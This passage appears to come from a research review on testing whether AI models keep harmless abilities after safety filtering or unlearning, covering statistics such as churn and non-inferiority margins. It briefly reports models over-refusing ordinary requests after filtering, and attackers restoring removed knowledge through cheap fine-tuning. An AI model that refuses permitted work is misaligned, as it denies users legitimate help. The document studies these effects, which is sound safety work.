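In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use Selective Gradient Masking, which keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small reserved part of the network. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set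 the reserved weights to zero.

They measured the average loss across three neighbouring fields: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles from biology or these three fields.

| Training method | Loss in neighbouring fields | Loss in biology |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Lowest | Lowest |
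| Narrow filter (biology only) | Second lowest | Second lowest |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Second highest | Highest |
| Broad filter (biology and neighbours) | Highest | Second highest |

Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology knowledge than the broad filter and did less damage to the three neighbouring fields. However, that damage is averaged across the three fields, so small losses in two of them could hide a large loss in medicine.

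Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on general topics such as culture and history, because those topics made up a larger share of their training. A retention test limited to general topics would therefore have shown an improvement from the narrow filter, even though performance in neighbouring fields got worse.

O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, so they could use ordinary benchmarks. They tested general ability with 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). They tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and they report no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

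A separate biology score is good practice, but these questions cover general biology. The filter's list of forbidden terms included words such as "pathogen", so questions from a microbiology course would be a more demanding test. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether models could use hazardous biology that they had not learned but were given in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not. A virologist who wants help reading a paper might care more about this difference than about MMLU scores.

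The same classification problem arises in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. Removing viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats (a unit of prediction error), which was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02.

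Maiwald and colleagues wanted performance to fall on all viral proteins, but most of the loss was on viruses that infect humans and are not on the study's list of pathogens of concern. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction error.

The model's predictions about mutations followed the same pattern. Their correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An HIV researcher would reasonably call the larger drop damage, although the study counts it as effective filtering.

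### Separating harmful and harmless requests inside a model

Other researchers try to separate harmful uses from helpful ones more precisely in a model that is already trained. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts from pairs of requests that share a subject and much of their vocabulary, only one of which is harmful. For example, one request might be about checking a security patch and the other about exploiting the flaw it fixes.

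The method records a layer's activations on the harmless requests and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, the method changes the layer's weights W as follows:

new W = W + ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

ΔW is the change learned from hazardous text, and I is the identity matrix. If an activation lies entirely along the protected directions, multiplying it by (I − VVᵀ) gives zero, so the edit does not change how that layer processes it. This guarantee applies only to the directions in V, which come from the harmless half of the pairs. The table shows results for four models with three to four billion parameters, with V capturing 95% of the variation.

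| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | WMDP cyber questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 100 → 100 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 100 → 100 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

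Ronchetti's "boundary accuracy" is the share of harmless requests a model answers, counting any reply that is not a refusal, even an incorrect one. Granite's boundary accuracy rose slightly while its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Boundary accuracy also did not change for a version of Qwen edited without the protection, so it gives no evidence that the protection preserved anything.

Qwen learned to refuse most of the harmful requests it had answered before, but its score on the hazardous knowledge questions barely changed. Ronchetti acknowledges that someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to pick one. Whenever the hazardous knowledge score fell substantially, the MMLU score fell too. The method therefore separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well in one model, but did not separate harmful from harmless knowledge in any model.

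### Abilities that help prevent harm

Some dual-use abilities should be preserved because people use them to prevent harm. They include recognising dangerous requests, defending computer systems, tracking disease and supporting people in a crisis. An intervention that damages these abilities could make people less safe even if it makes the model harder to misuse.

Of these four, the filtering studies measure recognition most directly. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, as a stand-in for refusing hazardous requests. Models trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

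A model can apparently learn to refuse a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. If so, it should struggle to make distinctions within the removed subject. Consistent with this, small token-filtered models were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could use token filtering to make a model refuse all of medicine, but would find it harder to make the model refuse only the dangerous part.

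The result may not extend to other kinds of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They suggest that a model needs to have seen toxic language to recognise and avoid it, but can't give precise scientific instructions it never learned.

Defensive security is harder to assess because many studies measure only offensive skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised at launch to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the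 improvement.

Moonshot had reason to reduce Kimi's hacking skill itself. According to the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when British and American government evaluators tested it. But the small reduction in K3.1 Pro suggests that much of its hacking skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro rivals the best American models at coding, but a comparison with competitors doesn't show how much the removal reduced its coding ability. Improvements over Kimi K3 can't show this either, because the new model received substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which could have raised its coding scores by more than the removal lowered them. To measure the loss, Moonshot would have to compare how well the versions that scored 90.5% and 81% do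 ordinary programming and defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws.

The WMDP experiments measured knowledge of computer security before and after unlearning, and Yi-34B's score fell 38 points. But they used exam questions, which may be a poor measure of whether a model can help a hospital secure its network. Ronchetti's harmless requests are closer to real work, though a test of defensive skill would also have to check whether the answers are right.

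Rathi and Radford's definitions keep epidemiology and public health but remove virology, immunology and disease. This split is awkward for disease surveillance, because a health agency would need knowledge from both groups to interpret an outbreak. Their paper's retention results do not score epidemiology separately, so we can't tell how much of it remains once the medical knowledge is removed.

The protein models provide another indirect measure, because a laboratory tracking new variants of a virus could use predictions about mutations to decide which ones to study. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. The study did not test whether this loss would affect surveillance.

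Crisis support raises a similar problem. Rathi and Radford keep psychology and mental illness but remove symptoms and treatments. A model filtered this way might respond kindly to someone who says they have taken an overdose, but not know that the person needs urgent treatment even if they feel well. The main retention results in these filtering studies do not cover such conversations. Over-refusal benchmarks come closer, but a model can pass them by answering an alarming question without noticing that the person is in danger.

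### Remove the whole area, draw a fine boundary or restrict access

The best argument for removing a whole area of knowledge is that it allows for mistakes in filtering, since harmful facts turn up in harmless documents and no classifier finds them all. Knowledge that a model never learned is also harder to restore than knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much training text to undo the strongest token filtering as to undo RMU, an unlearning method.

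The main weakness is that legitimate users lose the most, sometimes for little extra safety. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In a 650-million-parameter model, the broader filter removed 42 times as many entries but increased the damage to viral prediction only from 0.102 to 0.161 nats. Even after broad filtering, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than 80 dollars of computing time, which would help an attacker as much as a vaccine laboratory.

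A finer boundary between the abilities to remove and those to keep would preserve more of what people need. A security team and an attacker may study the same flaw, but only the attacker needs a working exploit. In the protein experiments, removing some virus families had little effect on predictions for most others, which suggests that a narrow filter can sometimes work.

Viral families, however, are easier to separate than the facts in a textbook. Knowing how a virus enters a cell can help someone design a drug to block entry or make the virus more infectious. Ronchetti's results suggest that, in language models, it is easier to draw a fine boundary between requests than between pieces of knowledge. A boundary between requests can still be useful, but anyone who can modify the model may be able to remove it.

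Restricting access avoids having to separate the knowledge. The developer gives vetted users, such as vaccine researchers and security teams, a full model and everyone else a reduced one. Selective Gradient Masking produces both versions in a single training run, since the developer can save the full model before setting the reserved weights to zero. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the filtered model and, for trusted users, letting it look up the missing knowledge in a database.

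This seems the most promising way for a company that controls its model to handle knowledge that defenders need. It does not work once the full weights are public, so Moonshot could not have relied on it for an open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Vetting also excludes many people with good reasons to ask. A large security company could probably prove its identity and purpose, but a small hospital might lack the staff to apply, and a medical student would probably not qualify for a scheme meant for biosecurity laboratories. If the full model keeps its knowledge of virology but the public version loses it, the developer can claim to have preserved the ability only for vetted users. The public version needs its own retention test because the student will use that version.

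## How small a loss can a test rule out?

After deciding which abilities a model should keep, a developer needs a test large enough to show that the model kept them. A small test often misses a loss that matters. Researchers often compare two scores, find no statistically significant drop and conclude that the model kept the ability, but that conclusion holds only if the test would have detected such a loss.

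### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose an addition to existing unlearning methods. To look for side effects, they compared two unlearned versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained with the SimNPO method alone and one with SimNPO plus their addition. The SimNPO-only version solved 74 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and the version with the addition solved 68, a fall of 3.7 percentage points. They report that this difference is 0.67 standard errors and that no difference on any benchmark exceeds 1.2 standard errors, so they describe general capability as "preserved".

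A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If 3.66 points is 0.67 standard errors, one standard error is about 5.46 points, and the 95% interval for the change is:

−3.66 ± 1.96 × 5.46 = −14.4 to +7.0 points

The second version solved six fewer of the 164 problems. A claim about programming ability also covers other problems of the same kind, and the interval estimates the difference on those. It ranges from a modest gain to a loss of almost a third of the first version's score.

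The same calculation gives very different intervals for other benchmarks in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.7 | −14.4 to +7.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | About 500 | −0.6 | −6.8 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.4 |

The MMLU result is good evidence against a loss of more than a point, but the HumanEval result is weak evidence against anything short of a collapse. Tang and Khanna apply the same standard to gains as to losses, which is fair, but they use the word "preserved" for both results. Neither of the versions they compare is the original model, so the comparison also can't show how much SimNPO itself reduced these abilities.

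These intervals are probably wider than necessary. The reported HumanEval standard error matches a calculation that treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems, but both versions answered the same problems. A better calculation uses the number of problems on which the two versions' results differ.

### Churn

Let g be the share of questions that a model gets right only after an intervention, and l the share that it gets right only before. Then:

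net change = g − l

churn = g + l

A benchmark score shows only the net change, so newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured both the net change in accuracy and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, which they called "flips", in models compressed by quantization. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

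Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a right answer on a four-choice question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues traced this to the model's confidence. When a model is right, its first choice tends to be far more probable than its second, so small errors seldom reverse them, but the two are closer when it is wrong, so small errors reverse them more often.

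For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, one four-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization would then make 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If four in ten of those 53 changed to the correct letter, the model would gain 21 right answers. Its score would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, although 5.1% of the questions had switched between right and wrong.

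Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in public evaluation records. The study covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark or part of one. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

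Singh also examined published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a margin declared in advance or question-by-question results for the benchmarks it relied on. The claims may still be true. Singh had enough detail on 11 of them to estimate whether the evaluation was large enough to support a 2-point margin, and for 10 it was.

Churn doesn't always mean damage. A compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, so every changed answer counts against it, but a safety intervention is meant to change the model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) also notes that closeness to the original and accuracy on a task don't always go together. Churn matters in a retention test because it can reveal losses that gains elsewhere have cancelled, and because it determines how precisely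 the test measures the net change.

### Question-by-question results after other kinds of training

All of this evidence concerns compression. Nobody appears to have published similar data on safety interventions, showing which answers on a standard benchmark were right and wrong before and after. The closest result for unlearning is in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which tracks whether a model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to questions about facts close to the removed ones. Most answers stayed the same. How the rest changed depended on the unlearning method, and some models stopped giving any of the three permitted answers. These changes of answer don't translate directly into gains and losses.

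Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted gains and losses separately for almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses overall, which were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics.

They also corrected for lucky guesses. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, and its guesses before and after training are unrelated, the share of questions it loses by chance is:

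l_chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

For a model that scores 60% on four-choice questions both times, the formula puts chance losses at 5.3%. Chance gains would be equally common, so guessing alone would produce 10.7% churn, more than twice the median of 4.8% that Singh found for the newer compressed models. Closely related models probably repeat most of their guesses, in which case the formula removes too much. It suits Harmon and colleagues' experiments better, because they had the models choose words partly at random.

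Churn rates from compression are only a starting guess until someone publishes such data for safety interventions. Severe damage must produce more churn, because churn can't be smaller than the net change in score. When RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's virology score by 26.5 points, the result changed on at least 26.5% of the virology questions.

### Testing against a margin

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed and checks for evidence against it. If the test is too small, it may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption even when there was a loss. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin m, so the developer needs enough evidence to show that the loss is smaller.

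The evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the change and checks whether its lower end is above −m. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so the test passes a model whose true loss equals the margin m about 5% of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends the stricter 95% interval. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below +m.

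The table applies a 2-point margin to three invented results and to HumanEval.

| 90% interval for the change (points) | Significant drop? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.9 to +0.9 | No | Yes |
| −4.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No |
| −12.6 to +5.3 (HumanEval) | No | No |

A drop can therefore be real and still acceptably small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measures how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that breaks its work into steps. One scaffold, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect overall, but the effect was within the study's margin of ±2 points. In separate tests of the study's three scaffolds on each benchmark, only 4 of 12 comparisons met that margin.

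A retention claim usually needs only the one-sided test, because it isn't a problem if a model gets better at virology questions it was supposed to keep. *Learning What to Forget* similarly sets a one-sided rule against any fall in MMLU, because a rise may be noise or a harmless side effect.

### How many questions a test needs

For each question, let d be −1 if the model loses the right answer, +1 if it gains it and 0 otherwise. If the true net change is zero, the variance of d equals the churn, p_d, and the standard error of the average of d over n questions is √(p_d / n).

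The test passes if the measured change is above −m by at least z_α standard errors, where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The evaluator also wants an undamaged model to pass most of the time. For an 80% chance, called 80% power, the gap between zero and the pass mark must be another z_β = 0.842 standard errors. Together these give:

m = (z_α + z_β) × √(p_d / n)

n = (z_α + z_β)² × p_d / m²

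Singh's median churn for MMLU is 0.14. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,656. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, a 2-point margin would require 7,727 questions.

The table uses the first formula to show the smallest margin that each test could support with 80% power.

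| Test | Questions | Churn 5% | Churn 14% | Churn 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | 100 | 5.6 points | 9.3 points | 12.4 points |
| MMLU virology | 166 | 4.3 points | 7.2 points | 9.7 points |
| MMLU professional law | 1,534 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |

The virology questions easily revealed RMU's damage to Zephyr-7B, but they can't show that a gentler method did almost no damage. If 14% of the answers switch between right and wrong after the intervention, the questions can reliably rule out only losses above about 7 points. To pass with a 2-point loss allowed, a model's measured score would have to rise by about 2.8 points.

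A company that tutors medical students could pool the six medical subjects in MMLU. Their 1,111 questions would support a margin of 2.8 points at the same churn, but pooling brings back dilution, because a gain in anatomy could hide a loss in virology. Writing more virology questions avoids this but takes more work.

Singh's figures suggest that GPQA needs only 749 questions for a 2-point margin, although it is much harder than MMLU. Singh concludes that churn, not difficulty, determines how many questions a test needs. That follows from the formula, but the two benchmarks' churn rates aren't directly comparable. Judging by the counts of comparisons, the GPQA figures all come from newer, gentler compression methods and the MMLU figures from older ones. A developer should therefore measure churn in a small trial run before deciding how many questions to use. The full GPQA has only 448 questions,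 too few for a 2-point margin by Singh's estimate.

A non-inferiority test with 2,164 questions has 80% power. Singh presents the same number as giving 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test, but there the power is only 60%, because an undamaged model can fail by scoring too low or too high, and each happens 20% of the time. To reach 80% power, each must happen only 10% of the time, which raises z_β to 1.282 and the number of questions needed to 2,998. The correction doesn't affect the ten published evaluations that Singh found large enough, because each could detect a difference of one point or less.

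All these numbers assume that the intervention did no damage. If it lowered the score by one point, it would pass a test with 2,164 questions and a 2-point margin only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,656 questions, because the test would have to distinguish a one-point loss from a two-point loss. Developers who expect a small loss should account for it when choosing the number of questions. Otherwise, their model will probably fail even though its loss is within the margin.

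### Choosing the margin

Medicine has a well-established way to justify a margin. A non-inferiority trial compares a new drug with an existing one, often because the new drug is safer or easier to take. Using earlier trials, researchers first make a cautious estimate of how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. The margin must be smaller than that benefit, or a useless drug could pass. Researchers then decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up in exchange for the new drug's advantages.

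Suppose earlier trials show that the existing drug prevents at least six deaths per 100 patients. A margin of six extra deaths per 100 would allow a new drug that does nothing. If doctors insist on keeping at least half the benefit, the margin is three. For a fatal disease, they might well insist on keeping a larger share.

A retention test has a similar upper limit, the gap between the original score and guessing. Zephyr-7B's 52.4% on virology was only 27.4 points above chance, so a ten-point margin would let the model lose more than a third of the knowledge the test can measure. The second step depends on what users need and how much safety the intervention adds. A tutoring company might accept a larger loss in law than in clinical knowledge, where a wrong answer could eventually harm a patient.

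Few papers on language models give a reason for their margin, but some do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and also reports results for 1, 3 and 5 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin to test whether the puzzles are equally difficult in both languages, because its difficulty bands have that tolerance. Four of the 12 models it tested had significantly different scores in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, and still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for matching the difficulty of puzzles, but a retention test that used it would pass a model that had lost nearly five points.

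*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a technical reason for a very strict limit. Across 50 unlearning runs, further training could restore only the hazardous knowledge that a model had lost after disruption to the retain set passed 0.1%. Because this limit protects the safety benefit itself, it can be far below the smallest loss users would notice.

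*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of picking a round number. Noise is a poor basis for a retention test, because the least precise test would then allow the largest loss.

The evaluator also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model would pass if the evaluator could widen the margin afterward. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, calls its equivalence analysis exploratory because a reviewer suggested the 7-point margin after the main results were in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each result would pass and calls these values "exclusion bounds", not evidence of equivalence. Publishing such a bound is still useful because readers can compare it with a margin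 of their own.

Small accepted losses can also add up. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a much worse drug, which trial statisticians call biocreep. The same can happen to a model when developers apply one intervention after another. Tang and Khanna ran four rounds of unlearning on news articles. With the SimNPO method, the score on articles the model should remember fell from 0.475 after the first round to 0.298 after the fourth. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its bounds don't limit the gradual accumulation of smaller effects. Developers can prevent this accumulation by always measuring the loss from the original model.

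### Testing many abilities at once

The more abilities an evaluator tests, the more likely some result will be wrong by chance. How to correct for this depends on what the evaluator is claiming.

When the aim is to find damage, running many tests risks false alarms. An evaluator who tests each of MMLU's 57 subjects for a significant drop, with a 5% error rate per test, should expect about three false alarms if the model has lost nothing. A common correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

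Developers need the same correction when they test many abilities and then claim that the ones that passed are intact. *PRISM* makes five equivalence claims, so it uses a 98% interval for each, which allows a 1% chance of error at either end. *NOLLI* applies Holm's method, a less wasteful version of the correction, to its 12 models. With five abilities, the simple correction raises the number of questions needed for each by about 60%.

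A developer who claims that every ability on the list is intact doesn't need this correction. If that claim is wrong, at least one ability has lost more than its margin, and the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test of that ability. Adding more tests can't raise the chance of a false overall pass, because the model has to pass them all.

An undamaged model may still fail. Suppose a developer tests 20 abilities with 80% power each. If the results are independent, an undamaged model passes all 20 tests only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires almost 99% power per test. With 14% churn and a 2-point margin, that takes about 5,400 questions per ability, or 108,000 in total. In practice, developers will have to keep the list short, accept wider margins for less important abilities, or claim only that the intervention preserved most of the listed abilities.

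### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far treat the model after the intervention as fixed. That is right for a company that tests the exact model it will release. But a research paper usually claims that a method preserves abilities, and the same method can produce a better or worse model depending on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples.

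Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, repeating every run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from randomness in the replies. The study shows that results can vary when training is repeated, but it measured safety, so it doesn't show how much retained abilities vary.

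Variation is sometimes smaller. Tang and Khanna ran SimNPO with three seeds, and its combined score for forgetting and utility ranged only from 0.688 to 0.692. They did only one run of the comparison that includes HumanEval.

Two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh ran each method with five samples on four models and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample determined which method had higher accuracy.

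If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and k is the number of runs, the standard error of a method's average change is roughly:

SE = √(σ² / k + p_d / n)

Adding questions reduces only the second term. In Singh's experiment with GPTQ on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU accuracy varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. An unlearning method that varied as much would need at least 12 training runs to support a 2-point margin, even with all 14,042 MMLU questions. A researcher with only one run cannot estimate σ from it and can make a claim only about that model.

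### Answer extraction

The program that scores the answers can change a model's measured score more than the intervention does. Singh had a small Qwen model answer 1,000 GSM8K problems and scored the same text under two rules. The score was 23.2% under a strict rule that accepted only a final answer in an exact format, and 56.6% under a more flexible one. The model often put a dollar sign before the number, and the strict rule rejected those answers.

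If safety training changes how a model formats its answers, a strict scoring rule will record a loss even though the model still solves the problems. Choosing the rule in advance doesn't prevent this, because a rule that scores the original model correctly can still score the new one incorrectly.

A bad rule can also hide real damage. If it rejects most answers from both models, both scores are near zero and any difference between them shrinks. Similarly, two drugs in a clinical trial look alike if most patients in both groups stop taking them. This makes an ordinary trial less likely to succeed, but it can help a poor drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

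Other evaluation settings also affect results, so subtracting a published score from a new one is risky. Singh changed the evaluation setup of one uncompressed model in five ways, including the prompt format and the scoring rule. Each change altered the results on 0.8 to 1.6 times as many questions as compressing the model did. In 36 of the public comparisons that Singh tried to include, the two models had not answered the same questions.

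Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by running both models themselves with identical settings and saving every answer. They can then score the saved answers under two extraction rules, which takes almost no extra work, and read a sample of the rejected ones to see whether they were wrong or only written in a form the rule didn't recognize.

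## How should the list of protected abilities be drawn up?

Even a very large test gives no information about an ability that the evaluator left out. Researchers have tried many parts of a selection procedure separately, and together these suggest seven steps:

1. State the claim and the intended uses.
2. List abilities from three sources: real use, the intervention's likely side effects, and the harm a loss would cause.
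3. Write questions at increasing distances from the target, and score both ability and behaviour.
4. Set a margin for each ability according to the stakes.
5. Search for losses that the list missed, then estimate how common they are from fresh questions.
6. Train a harmless control model, and keep the final test out of training and model selection.
7. Publish the result for every question.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a company runs an assistant for hospital doctors and nurses and wants to remove virology knowledge that could help someone turn a virus into a weapon.

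### Stating the claim

The company should first write down who uses the assistant, what they use it for and where the removal should stop. It might decide to remove methods for making a virus spread more easily but keep explanations of how a virus enters a cell. If it decides this before unlearning, it can't later describe an unwelcome loss as intended.

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 articles on benchmarks, similarly advises benchmark developers to define what they are measuring, admit what they leave out and measure the components separately. In 61.2% of the articles, the ability being measured consisted of several smaller ones. "Medical knowledge" also combines several abilities, so the company's claim should name them, such as diagnosing viral infections and checking drug doses.

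### Listing abilities from three sources

The most direct source is a random sample of the questions people have asked, which the company could sort by subject after removing patients' details. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, argues that benchmarks built for unlearning may not reflect a model's actual performance, and recommends the internal tests that developers already run before releasing a model. Those tests are a good start, but both they and past questions underrepresent rare emergencies.

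The list should also include abilities the intervention is likely to damage. RMU makes a model's activations meaningless on text about viruses, so the company should test the model on questions that mention a virus in passing. If it uses refusal training, it should test for over-refusal. Training a model on invented facts could plausibly make it invent more elsewhere, so *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) added HaluEval, a collection of tests for made-up answers, to MMLU and TruthfulQA.

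Intuition about which subjects are related may be a poor guide to an intervention's side effects. *Reviving Your MNEME* compares a model's activations before and after an intervention, has a language model describe the features that changed, and matches the descriptions to subjects. After RMU, this method identified the affected MMLU subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy on three models. Random guessing was 47% accurate, and asking GPT-4o which subjects sounded related was much less accurate than comparing activations.

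A second experiment in the same paper, on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, is less convincing. The method found only 63% of the damaged subjects. Random guesses picked only damaged subjects, so there may have been few or no intact ones for the method to rule out. The company could add subjects to its list by comparing activations, but the comparison isn't a good reason to remove any.

The third source is the harm a mistake could cause. For each task, clinicians can ask what would happen if the assistant got it wrong and nobody noticed. This adds abilities that the other two sources might miss, such as recognising that several patients with the same unusual symptoms could mean an outbreak is starting. Few questions in the logs would concern this, but a missed outbreak could harm many people.

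### Writing the questions

Unlearning tends to do the most damage to abilities close to the target, but some methods also damage abilities far from it, as *RippleBench* and *PREUNLEARN* found. The company should therefore write questions at several distances from the target: introductory virology, then other infections and immunology, then the rest of medicine, then general tasks such as drafting a letter.

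It also matters how closely the wording of retention questions matches that of the questions to forget. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removes knowledge of topics such as the Challenger disaster. Some of its retention questions copy the form of the questions to forget but concern something unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. The company could likewise reuse the phrasing of a hazardous question about viral transmission to ask about hospital hygiene.

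Once an ability is on the list, research on construct validity helps with choosing the questions that test it. *Measuring what Matters* found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of AIME, whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take the exam without calculators. A good score therefore doesn't predict performance on larger numbers. A test of dose calculations has the same weakness if every patient in it weighs 70 kilograms.

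This literature doesn't settle which abilities deserve protection. It helps an evaluator judge whether 700 questions represent "diagnosing viral infections", but not whether that ability matters more than writing discharge letters.

Behavioural testing adds a way to break an ability into specific checks. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The evaluator draws a grid with abilities as rows and three kinds of test as columns:

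- A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples of one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and expects the same answer.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction.

CheckList exposed failures that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. BERT, an early language model, was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions meant the same thing, but it failed on 98% of simple pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList created more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

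For the hospital assistant, an invariance test could replace a drug's brand name with its generic name. A directional test could add a penicillin allergy to a case and check that the assistant stops recommending amoxicillin. The company would run each pair through both models, because only an increase in failures counts as a loss.

Thaker and colleagues in effect ran an invariance test when they replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The RMU model's accuracy on college biology fell by nearly 30 points, although its score on the unmodified questions had fallen by only five. A version with added latent adversarial training did worse than random guessing in every category they checked.

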